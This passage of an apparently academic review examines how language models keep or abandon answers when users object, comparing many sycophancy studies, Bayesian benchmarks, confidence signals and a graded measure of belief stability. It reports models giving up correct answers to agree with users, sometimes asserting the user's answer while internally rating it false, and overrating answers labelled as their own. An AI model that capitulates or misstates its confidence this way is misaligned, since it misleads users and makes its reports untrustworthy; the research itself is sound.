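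A careful reasoner would show the same pattern, though, because it would rely less on its memory where that memory is less reliable. Models are right much more often about things their training text mentions frequently. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the base model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in twelve languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports that model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in recall of scholarly references across 16 models.

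Suppose a document is right 80% of the time, and a model's stored answers are right 95% of the time about famous films and 40% of the time about obscure ones. Suppose also that the document and the model disagree, that exactly one of them is right, and that their errors are independent. For a famous film, the odds in favour of the stored answer are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, so it is right with a probability of about 83%. For an obscure film, they are 0.40 × 0.20 to 0.60 × 0.80, or about 14%. The model should therefore keep its answer about the famous film and accept the document's answer about the obscure one. Consistent with this, most of the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment adopted the false answer less often on popular subjects, but four of the five still adopted it on more than half of the most viewed ones.

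Models may learn from their training text when to rely on stored answers and when to defer to the prompt. According to *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, they keep stored answers about facts they are confident of and defer to the prompt on less familiar ones. In the paper's experiments with artificial training text, models learned to balance the two sources only when documents repeated information, sometimes contradicted themselves, and covered some facts far more than others, so frequency alone was not enough.

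Confidence based on frequency is only as reliable as the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, with 50% meaning no preference. When one consistent false rule produced all the errors, it gave the correct solution 48.8%. In a different design, models did slightly prefer the correct solution over a single false rule. If the training text repeated a falsehood consistently enough, a model's confidence in it could presumably become as firm as its confidence in a truth.

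It would help to tell the two explanations apart if the comparison included only facts that the model gives correctly, and with equal probability, when nothing contradicts them. Otherwise, the model may resist more on famous subjects just because it had no correct answer for the others, or gave that answer a lower probability from the start. The false answers should also be equally plausible, for instance Kraków instead of London, so that the model cannot reject them for other reasons.

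Testing the same fact in another language would separate the fact from its wording. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B could recall some facts in languages where they were rare, mostly because they were common in English. If resistance comes from word association, it should be weak in a language where the two names seldom occur together, but if it depends on the fact itself, it should carry over from English. The test would work only for facts that the model can recall in both languages, and Liu and colleagues found that such transfer was limited and occurred mainly for certain relations between named things.

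Experimenters could also vary how trustworthy the source of the contradicting sentence is. An atlas should change a reasonably confident model's answer more than a character in a comic novel does, and the difference should be greatest where the model's knowledge is weakest. Word association gives no reason to expect this, as long as the two versions contain the same names in the same positions. Experimenters who control the training text could also compare a claim repeated in a thousand copies of one article with a claim that a thousand writers make independently, keeping the word counts equal.

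## Short answers challenged with and without a replacement answer

In the experiments with capitals, the contradiction usually appeared in the prompt before the model answered, whereas in conversation the user typically objects after the model answers. Early experiments on this second case used objections that gave no reason and no alternative answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models classification questions, such as whether an argument is valid, and then replied with one of five challenges. On average over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17 points. "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57%.

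In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) put a similar objection to five chat assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 changed 86%. In one exchange, an assistant correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India.

This could reasonably be read as weak belief. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) treated the ability to "hold and defend its belief" against a user as a deeper test of understanding than a correct first answer. Laban and colleagues found that all ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, and attributed this to greater uncertainty about the wrong ones. If they are right, answers that survive a challenge should be more reliable than unchallenged ones, and they are slightly more reliable. GPT-4's first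 answers were right about 88% of the time, and it changed 10.4% of the right ones and 30.3% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the answers it kept were right about 91% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also asked the assistants how confident they were, and removed that exchange before continuing the conversation. Accuracy fell after the challenge in much the same way even for answers with stated confidence above 95%. GPT-4's average stated confidence was 98.9% both before and after the challenge. Stated confidence and resistance can't both have been good measures of how strongly these models believed their answers.

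### Separating the objection from the answer

A user who says "No, it was India" rejects the model's answer and supplies another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the rejection from the replacement answer by keeping the question and the model's first answer fixed and varying only the user's next message. The user could ask again, agree, or say that the answer was wrong, and could supply the correct answer, a plausible false one, or none. Tran then recorded whether the model was right both times, wrong both times, or changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

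In the main experiments, eight post-trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered short factual questions. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 trivia questions. The model got 119 right and 81 wrong at first.

| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers spoiled (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
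| Objects without an alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a false answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a false answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the answer a user supplies changes the model's response, while the user's stance does not. This holds when the user asks again or agrees, but it understates the effect of objecting. An objection with no alternative led the model to abandon 60% of its right answers, more than twice as many as an objection with a false answer attached. Tran describes the effect as added randomness, since the objection unsettles an answer without pointing to another. A trivia question has few right answers and many wrong ones, so a model that just tries something else will rarely correct an error. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports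 a similar imbalance. Under several styles of pushback, two small models switched from right answers to wrong ones about 42% and 43% of the time, but from wrong answers to right ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

The effect of supplying an answer persists when Tran's messages are reworded. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, messages with no answer led to corrections on an average of 2.6% of all items, and messages with the correct answer on 27.5%. The effect also appears outside Tran's experiments. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before and after a model answers. Among its milder objections, only the early version named an answer, so the effects of timing and naming an answer could not be separated. When Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, naming an answer raised the rate at which models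 followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

A challenge that supplies a replacement answer can also hide differences in credence that show up after a bare objection. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions so they could measure the model's log-odds between its own answer and the one the user would later suggest. They sorted correct answers into fifths by these log-odds. After a bare objection, the released post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers in the lowest fifth and between 6% and 52% of those in the highest.

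When the user instead wrote "I think the answer is" and named a wrong option, OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers, and the post-trained Mistral and Llama-3.1 gave up nearly all of theirs. Only Qwen2.5 still held its firmest answers much better than its loosest, giving up about a quarter of the former and nearly all of the latter. If the user's opinion counted as moderate evidence, it would reduce every lead by roughly the same amount and overturn the small leads first. Yao and colleagues therefore call it compliance when a model gives up firm and loose answers at similar rates. Post-trained models followed the same sentence on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came after they had answered.

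The distinction also holds in much stronger commercial models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them, mostly on short moral stories that the model had to judge "wrong" or "acceptable". They compared each challenged conversation with an otherwise identical one without the challenge, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user asserted the opposite one fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively.

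Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of challenge was −0.01, so a model that ranks as steadfast under one kind may rank as pliable under the other. The models ranked similarly under different strengths of the same kind of challenge. The lack of correlation between the two kinds is surprising because, with only two possible verdicts, rejecting one implies the other. The models evidently responded to more than what the user's message implied. Huang and Zhang caution that their assertions and disputes also differed in how confident they sounded, so naming the verdict may not explain the whole difference.

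### Errors that survive being asked again

When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B again, it corrected none of its 81 errors. Repeated re-asking had corrected two by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. Starting a fresh chat corrected none. But Tran had the model always choose its most probable next word, so a fresh chat largely repeated the original computation and was very unlikely to give a different answer. The result does show that these errors persisted without the model's earlier text.

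Repeating an answer when asked again was no sign that it was right. About two in five of the model's answers were wrong before the re-ask, and about two in five were wrong after it. The model may still have believed its wrong answers, since people also hold false beliefs firmly. The option to abstain is more informative. When Tran told the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and answered the rest wrongly. So the model could repeat an answer under questioning but withhold it when allowed to abstain. But it also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice, so the instruction may have encouraged abstention regardless of the model's confidence.

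Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the 81 errors, depending on the phrasing. Tran then set criteria in advance and repeated the test on four more sets of persistent errors from four models, including one with 32 billion parameters. Under the planned scoring, no message without an answer fixed 15% or more of the errors. Later tests on larger samples ruled out a rate of 15% or more for re-asking, fresh chats and abstention, but not for an "I don't know" turn that supplied no answer. None of the messages asked the model to reason step by step, and doing so might have fixed more errors.

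Tran also inserted single sentences retrieved from documents about each question. Four models together corrected 90 of 111 errors when the top-ranked sentence contained the answer and 20 of 330 when it did not. Among answers that had been right both before and after the question was repeated, only 30% to 78% were still right after the model read a sentence that lacked the answer. Keeping an answer when asked again therefore did not reliably predict keeping it after reading an unhelpful sentence.

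### Four confidence signals in one conversation

If a model had a single strength of belief in each answer, different ways of measuring its confidence should rise and fall together. Tran measured four signals before and after the user's message:

- **Stated confidence** is the number the model gives when asked how confident it is.
- **Sequence likelihood** is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, averaged so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.
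- **The frozen probe** is a probe that Tran trained to tell right first answers from wrong ones and then left unchanged. Its score is *s* = σ(*v* · *h*), where *h* is the average of the activations over the answer's words, *v* is the set of weights learned from first answers, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.
- **P(True)** is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false.

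The average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200 questions were as follows.

| The user's next message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

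Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed, and even when accuracy rose to 84.5%. Tran attributes this drop to the number of turns, but found it consistently only in this model. Likelihood rose when the model repeated itself, perhaps because text already in the conversation is easier to produce again.

The P(True) results may be the most informative about persuasion. When a false answer from the user replaced a right one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.845. Since it cannot exceed 1, its average after the fall must have been about 0.15 or lower. Tran interprets the fall as a response to contradiction, but it also suggests that the model was giving the user's answer while rating it as probably false. Consistent with this, P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well after the false suggestion as before. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen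 wrong one 85% of the time before the suggestion and 86% after. For likelihood, the figure fell from 85% to 63%.

Whether a model seems well calibrated after persuasion therefore depends on how its confidence is measured. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, separately at each turn. When Tran did this for the false suggestion, the error fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood, and barely changed for P(True).

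The probe had learned to recognise right answers, yet its score rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that the model kept when asked again. The score also rose when the model adopted a correct answer and fell when the model gave one up. Tran concludes that the score followed whichever answer the model kept rather than which answer was correct. The rise on kept wrong answers appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but those figures come from the questions used to train the probe. The probe separated right from wrong answers perfectly on those questions, so the scores for wrong answers started near zero and had almost no room to fall.

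On questions the probe had not seen, the score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and no probe trained on shuffled labels matched that rise. Llama-3-8B gave some support, as its score rose by 0.20 after Tran removed stray text from its answers. The result did not hold up in the other four models tested this way, and the score fell in Mistral and Phi-4. Even for Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence is only correlational, because Tran did not alter the activations to see whether the answer would change. This leaves open whether the probe meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition.

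Stated confidence shows a similar pattern when nobody challenges the model. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then had them decide whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated probabilities of the answer options generally predicted both about equally well. Stated confidence may thus partly reflect a model's readiness to stand by an answer, which is closer to attitude strength than to accuracy, though Tran's persistent errors show that readiness to repeat an answer is a separate matter.

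### Copying and persuasion

A model that repeats the user's answer may have been persuaded, or it may only have copied the wording. Among the errors that Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B corrected on two of the datasets, 70% to 91% of the new answers repeated the user's wording exactly. Qwen2.5-7B also accepted plain statements almost regardless of whether they were true. It accepted the correct answer on 70% of the questions it had got wrong, and it gave up its correct answer on 65% of the questions it had got right when the user stated a false one. Tran's scoring could count a rejection as agreement, since "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" contains both names. This inflated the figures for Mistral, which often restated the user's answer in a longer sentence.

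Other results are hard to explain by copying alone. Microsoft's Phi-4 got about 60 of the 200 trivia questions wrong and corrected 50 of them when the user objected and gave the correct answer. When the user objected and gave a false answer, it changed only 8 of its roughly 140 right answers. Phi-4 may have recognised many correct answers that it had failed to produce. It may also have held its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones. An experimenter could distinguish recognition from copying by suggesting a different false answer to the questions the model got wrong. A model that copies should adopt that answer as readily as the correct one.

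Qwen2.5-7B also did more than repeat the user's answer. When the user supplied a less common name for the correct answer, the model corrected 77% of its persistent errors, but only about half of the corrected answers used that exact name. In the other half, the model must have connected the name with something it had already learned.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) suggests how a supplied answer can take effect without changing what a model knows. The user's opinion reaches the point where the model forms its answer several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases which answer it retrieves. Disabling the attention heads involved made the model much less sycophantic but left its factual accuracy largely intact. On this account, the model neither adopts a new belief nor simply copies the last thing it read.

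Models also weigh a supplied answer by its apparent source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that four frontier models followed a false answer more often when told that its source had usually been right. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, so the models did not seem to be agreeing just to please the reader.

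The models that resisted most were not the most discerning. On a set in which half the suggestions were correct, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted users more largely because it tended not to revise its answers, whoever made the suggestion. It resembles the dogmatic people in Albarracín and Karan's review in this respect.

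In arithmetic, a model that changes its answer can show the calculation behind the change. Huang and Zhang asked models to track two counters through a series of steps, then challenged their answers. Under most of the civil challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when given an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers would class both models as yielding, although Sonnet 4.6 was often checking its answer and finding a mistake.

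## Whether the model can see its own earlier answer

When a user objects, the model can usually read its first answer further up in the conversation. Seeing that answer might be enough to make the model repeat it, even if it would answer differently were the question new. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, most models followed a false sentence less often after giving their own answer, but the wording of the prompt changed too. Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026), isolated the effect by having models answer twice, with the first answer either shown or hidden the second time.

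In the main task, the model chose between two latitudes for a city. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, got about 76% right. A second prompt described an adviser, another language model whose stated accuracy on these questions was between 50% (chance) and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it or offered no opinion, and the model then gave its final answer.

Researchers couldn't run the hidden condition on people, because people would remember their first answer. A model has no access to its first answer if the researcher leaves it out of the prompt, but its knowledge of geography is unchanged.

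### Answers kept with and without the first one in view

The table gives the share of first answers that each model kept when the adviser opposed them, averaged over advisers of different accuracy.

| Model | Kept, first answer hidden | Kept, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.2% | 60.8% |
| o1-preview | 18.2% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 16.2% |

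Low figures can be reasonable, since many of the advisers were more accurate than the model. The difference between the columns matters more. If a model would also have kept, when shown, every answer it kept when hidden, then Gemma 3 12B kept about three quarters of its shown answers only because it could see them. The share is 71% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57% for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4o gave way to opposing advice so readily, even when it could see its answer, that hiding the answer could reduce its resistance only slightly.

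Seeing its first answer did have a large effect on GPT-4o when the adviser offered no opinion. The model changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were shown, so it would have seemed almost perfectly stable to an experimenter who asked again in the same conversation. The hidden condition without advice resembles Converse's repeated interviews, and GPT-4o repeated its answer 64.8% of the time, almost the same rate as his voters. However, Converse's division into fixed opinions and random answers doesn't seem to fit these models, because Gemma 3 12B's rate of change in that condition fell steadily as its confidence in the first answer rose.

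Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. It also affects memory, as when people remember the option they picked as having good features it didn't have. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models on memory and evaluation tasks adapted from human studies and found signs of the same bias (*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*).

How often a model keeps its answer against opposing advice needs to be compared with how often it keeps its answer when the advice agrees. On a division task, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters kept its answer about two thirds of the time when the advice opposed it. But it changed its answer more often, 47.2% of the time, when the advice agreed with it, so it was apparently unable to use the advice at all.

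### How far advice should move an answer

Kumaran and colleagues took a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. This avoids asking the model how sure it is, which can itself make a model easier to persuade. They then compared the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. If *p* is the confidence in the first answer and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, the confidence after opposing advice should be

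*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds in favour of the first answer start at 4 to 1. This adviser disagrees with right answers 30% of the time and with wrong ones 70% of the time, so the disagreement multiplies the odds by 3/7. The odds fall to about 1.7 to 1, or 63% confidence. An ideal observer would lose 17 percentage points of confidence and keep the answer.

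When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. If that average applied to this case, the model's confidence would fall 43 points to 37%, and it would change its answer. Agreement moved its confidence 1.10 times as far as it should. The ratios for opposing advice were 3.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in GPT-4o.

Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for two language models with similar training. But shared mistakes can't explain how Gemma 3 12B responded to the worst advisers. An ideal observer abandons an answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, should never make it abandon an answer it favours. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched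 answers more than half the time on such an adviser's advice whenever its confidence was below 0.77, as if the adviser were right 77% of the time. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96.

The thresholds were also sharp, in that the model nearly always gave way below them and abruptly stopped doing so above them. So when its first answer was hidden, the model's remaining resistance did depend on its credence, although it needed far more confidence to keep its answer than it should have. The benchmark cannot detect any resilience beyond what credence explains, because the formula contains only *p* and *a*. Under that formula, confidence in two answers held at 80% should fall equally for the same *a*, however much evidence supports each.

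Seeing the first answer had the opposite effect. It raised confidence in that answer by about 0.21 in Gemma 3 12B, 0.20 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.14 in GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table shows how far each model's confidence in its first answer ended above or below the ideal observer's, on average. (The probabilities for o1-preview were not available.)

| Adviser | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
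|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| No opinion | shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposes | hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposes | shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Showing Gemma 3 12B its earlier answer made it overconfident. Its confidence was already right on average when the answer was hidden and nobody advised it, and seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city. The increase is therefore hard to defend by comparing the model to a person who sensibly trusts a sum they worked out yesterday.

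Gemma 3 27B overreacted heavily to opposing advice and also favored its own answer too much. When the answer was shown, the two errors happened to cancel, giving a result of +0.01, which looks close to ideal. An ordinary test of resistance always leaves the first answer in view, so it would have suggested that this model weighs contrary evidence very well. The errors didn't cancel in GPT-4o, which would have looked merely weak on such a test.

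### Whose answer it is

A model might keep a visible answer just by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always got right, and in some trials replaced its displayed answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it must have processed the question again. It still kept the obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of the trials that displayed one, and some of these included advice that supported the error.

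Models might also give more weight to information in the prompt than to what they learned in training. Another control used 400 invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model needed no stored knowledge. The model changed 33.2% of its answers when its earlier answers were hidden and 17.2% when they were shown, so the bias remained.

The effect of showing the answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. Only Gemma's own answer had an effect, which is hard to justify as a way of weighing evidence, because a similar model's answer is a second opinion, while Gemma's own answer mostly repeats what it can work out again. However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown,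 which may have led Gemma to discount its answer.

The attribution does not have to be true to have this effect. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale, and planted a position that the model had not favoured. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position to its real one in 91% of trials when the prompt called the planted position the model's own previous answer, compared with 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. Much of the effect came from the word "your". Across four models, removing it from the prompt significantly reduced adoption, while removing "Note that" did not.

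Newer models were much less susceptible to this. GPT-5.4 adopted 12% of the positions planted as its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max 42%. All of them still adopted these positions more often than ones attributed to another AI, though for GPT-5.4 the gap was only 5 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues tested an older generation of models, so repeating their experiment on current ones might show a smaller bias.

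Wang and Koch then took the trials in which a model had adopted the planted position and gave the model an argument for its original view. GPT-4o still preferred the planted position in 26% of these trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and the small Qwen-2.5 in 86%. Wang and Koch liken this to people defending a commitment. But the argument came in a separate prompt that repeated the planted position, so the model had no record of having agreed to it. The planted position may have swayed the model again on the same dilemmas where it had done so before. GPT-4o was also almost equally persistent whether the prompt had attributed the position to the model, the user or another AI.

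A similar effect appears without any counterargument. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured a model's confidence in the same exam answer when it was placed in the model's turn and when it was placed in the user's. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers from their own turn, depending on the method. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. A model that simply deferred to users would have been more confident in answers from the user's turn.

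They did this with all four options of each question, so the models also rated answers they would not have chosen. Only one option can be right, so their four ratings should add up to 100%. The ratings added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared in the model's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's. The models therefore gave extra confidence to almost any answer presented as their own, which made their ratings less coherent. Some of this extra confidence may come from wording, since one version asked about "your answer" when it appeared in the model's turn and "the answer" when it appeared in the user's.

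Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options, then used those arguments to challenge the same models after they had answered correctly in a new session. On average, the models abandoned 48.7% of their correct answers when the argument had no stated author and 55.7% when the prompt identified it as their own. The rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. If models favored their own conclusions, labeling the opposing argument as theirs should not have made them abandon more correct answers.

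### Readiness to commit

These results concern the words in the context, but a model might also enter some internal state of commitment when it answers. Kumaran found some evidence of this: a model's stated confidence predicts whether it commits to an answer or abstains better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. The gap averaged 0.16 across eight models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

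That gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level. Its confidence would then predict the decision better than it predicts the truth, even if it were only a rough estimate of the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer options could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning at length, what remained still predicted the decision (a median score of 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49).

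Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the model answered, before it had read anything about abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with a score of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was right with a score of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the score for predicting abstention was 0.68. Most of the readiness to commit therefore seems to arise once the model has an answer. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, so this internal state affects its behavior.

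This would satisfy something like Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition, but the state involved is only loosely connected with truth. It also gives no reason to think the commitment outlasts the conversation. The model saw its answer again when it decided whether to commit, and Kumaran did not test a condition in which the answer was hidden. The model computes the state from text that includes the answer, so without the answer it has nothing to compute the state from.

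### Commitment in people and in transcripts

If hiding a model's earlier answer removes most of its resistance, that part of the resistance comes from seeing the answer in the transcript, not from a lasting state of the model. The same effect led model D, in the invented example about Canberra, to defend the result of a coin toss. This part of the resistance would not help anyone predict how the model will answer the next user, or whether it will plan a trip consistent with its answer.

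One reply is that people also defend what they have said. In a 2007 experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had just chosen. Committing to a choice saves keeping every possibility in mind, and it suits creatures whose actions usually can't be undone. Sharot, De Martino and Dolan reported in 2009 that after people choose between two almost equally attractive options, they value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Commitment may therefore be one way human attitudes gain strength, and it would be unfair to discount it only in machines.

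This is a good reason not to call the effect a mere defect, but the human and model cases still differ. A person who values an option more after choosing it may still hold that preference and act on it a week later, in which case it meets the psychologists' criteria of persistence and impact. The model's preference ends with the conversation, unless another system saves the text and shows it to the model again. Commitment can help produce a strong attitude in people, but in these experiments no preference remained for it to strengthen once the text was gone.

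Hiding the model's first answer leaves everything it learned in training in place. If its resistance had come from that knowledge, most of the resistance should have remained. Someone who thinks resistance shows belief could object that the transcript is the model's memory, so hiding part of it is like giving a person amnesia. But a person who forgot the last five minutes would still know the capital of Australia and would still argue for it.

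The comparison with amnesia works better for conclusions that a model reaches during the conversation, such as the result of a long calculation or an inference from premises the user supplied. The transcript then holds both the answer and the reasons for it, and a model that lost both could hardly defend its view. But a model can also keep its answer after the reasons have changed. *DERELAB* (2026) measures how often this happens when new premises make a different answer correct. On rules that allow exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of conversations and GPT-5-mini in 2%. On problems about properties that pass from a category to its members, GPT-5.1's rate was only 5%, so its persistence depended heavily on the kind of reasoning. The study had no condition that hid the earlier answer, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.1 persisted because it could see that answer or because it misjudged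 the new premises.

An experimenter could test whether a model is defending its reasoning or just its earlier answer by deleting the stated conclusion from the transcript and leaving the reasoning in place. If the model then reaches the same conclusion and defends it as firmly as before, its resistance comes from the reasoning. If it abandons the conclusion much more easily, it was defending it mainly because it could see its earlier answer.

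## Equally probable beliefs that differ in how well they hold

How firmly a model keeps an answer may depend on what else it believes. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 both to Paris being in France and to Oslo being in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. It should then give up the Oslo claim more easily, even though the two probabilities are equal. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tried to measure this difference in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They scored how well each of a model's beliefs holds up alongside its other commitments, then challenged pairs of beliefs with nearly the same probability but different scores.

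They call the score graded belief stability. Despite the name, it is an attempt to measure resilience, not stability in the psychologists' sense.

### High probability and stably high probability

The score comes from a debate in philosophy about how belief relates to probability. According to the Lockean thesis, believing something means giving it a sufficiently high probability. Lotteries pose a well-known problem for this thesis. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Someone who follows the thesis therefore believes that each ticket will lose, but also believes that one of them will win.

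Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, proposed that belief corresponds instead to a "stably high degree of belief". *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* gives an exact condition. A claim *X* is stable at level *r* if

P(*X* | *Y*) > *r*

for every *Y* that is consistent with *X* and has a probability above zero. Here P(*X* | *Y*) is the probability of *X* on the supposition that *Y* is true.

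Let *X* be the claim that ticket 1 will lose, and let *Y* be the claim that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The two are consistent, since ticket 2 might win. But given *Y*, *X* has a probability of only one half, so with *r* at one half, *X* fails the condition despite its probability of 0.999999. If a racehorse has a 54% chance of winning, the claim that it will win meets the condition, provided that the only information considered is about which horse wins. Information consistent with its winning can at most rule out other horses, so its probability never falls below 0.54. Meeting Leitgeb's condition is therefore not just a matter of having a higher probability.

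*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. The lottery suggests how, since many ordinary beliefs resemble the one about ticket 1. Most people believe their car is still where they parked it, although they know thieves take some cars every night. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the idea that rational belief should be stable in Leitgeb's sense, and points out that his conditions relate probabilities at a single time. They describe what a believer would conclude on various suppositions, but not what the believer will do when somebody actually objects.

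### Graded stability

On Leitgeb's condition, a belief that fails under one supposition counts the same as a belief that fails under nearly all of them. Dies and colleagues replaced this verdict with a proportion. They drew up a list of statements, removed the ones the model disbelieves, and supposed each of the rest in turn. If *t* is the threshold for belief, the graded stability of a belief *P* is

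γ(*P*) = (number of other statements *x* not disbelieved for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other statements not disbelieved).

Suppose *t* is 0.5 and the model rejects none of these five statements: Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway, Surat is in India, Oslo is in Sweden, and the invented city of Norminsk is in the invented country of Jamoates. The model's belief that Paris is in France stays above 0.9 whichever of the other four statements it supposes, so its graded stability is 4/4, or 1. The belief that Oslo is in Norway holds under three of the suppositions but falls to 0.1 when the model supposes that Oslo is in Sweden, so its graded stability is 3/4, or 0.75.

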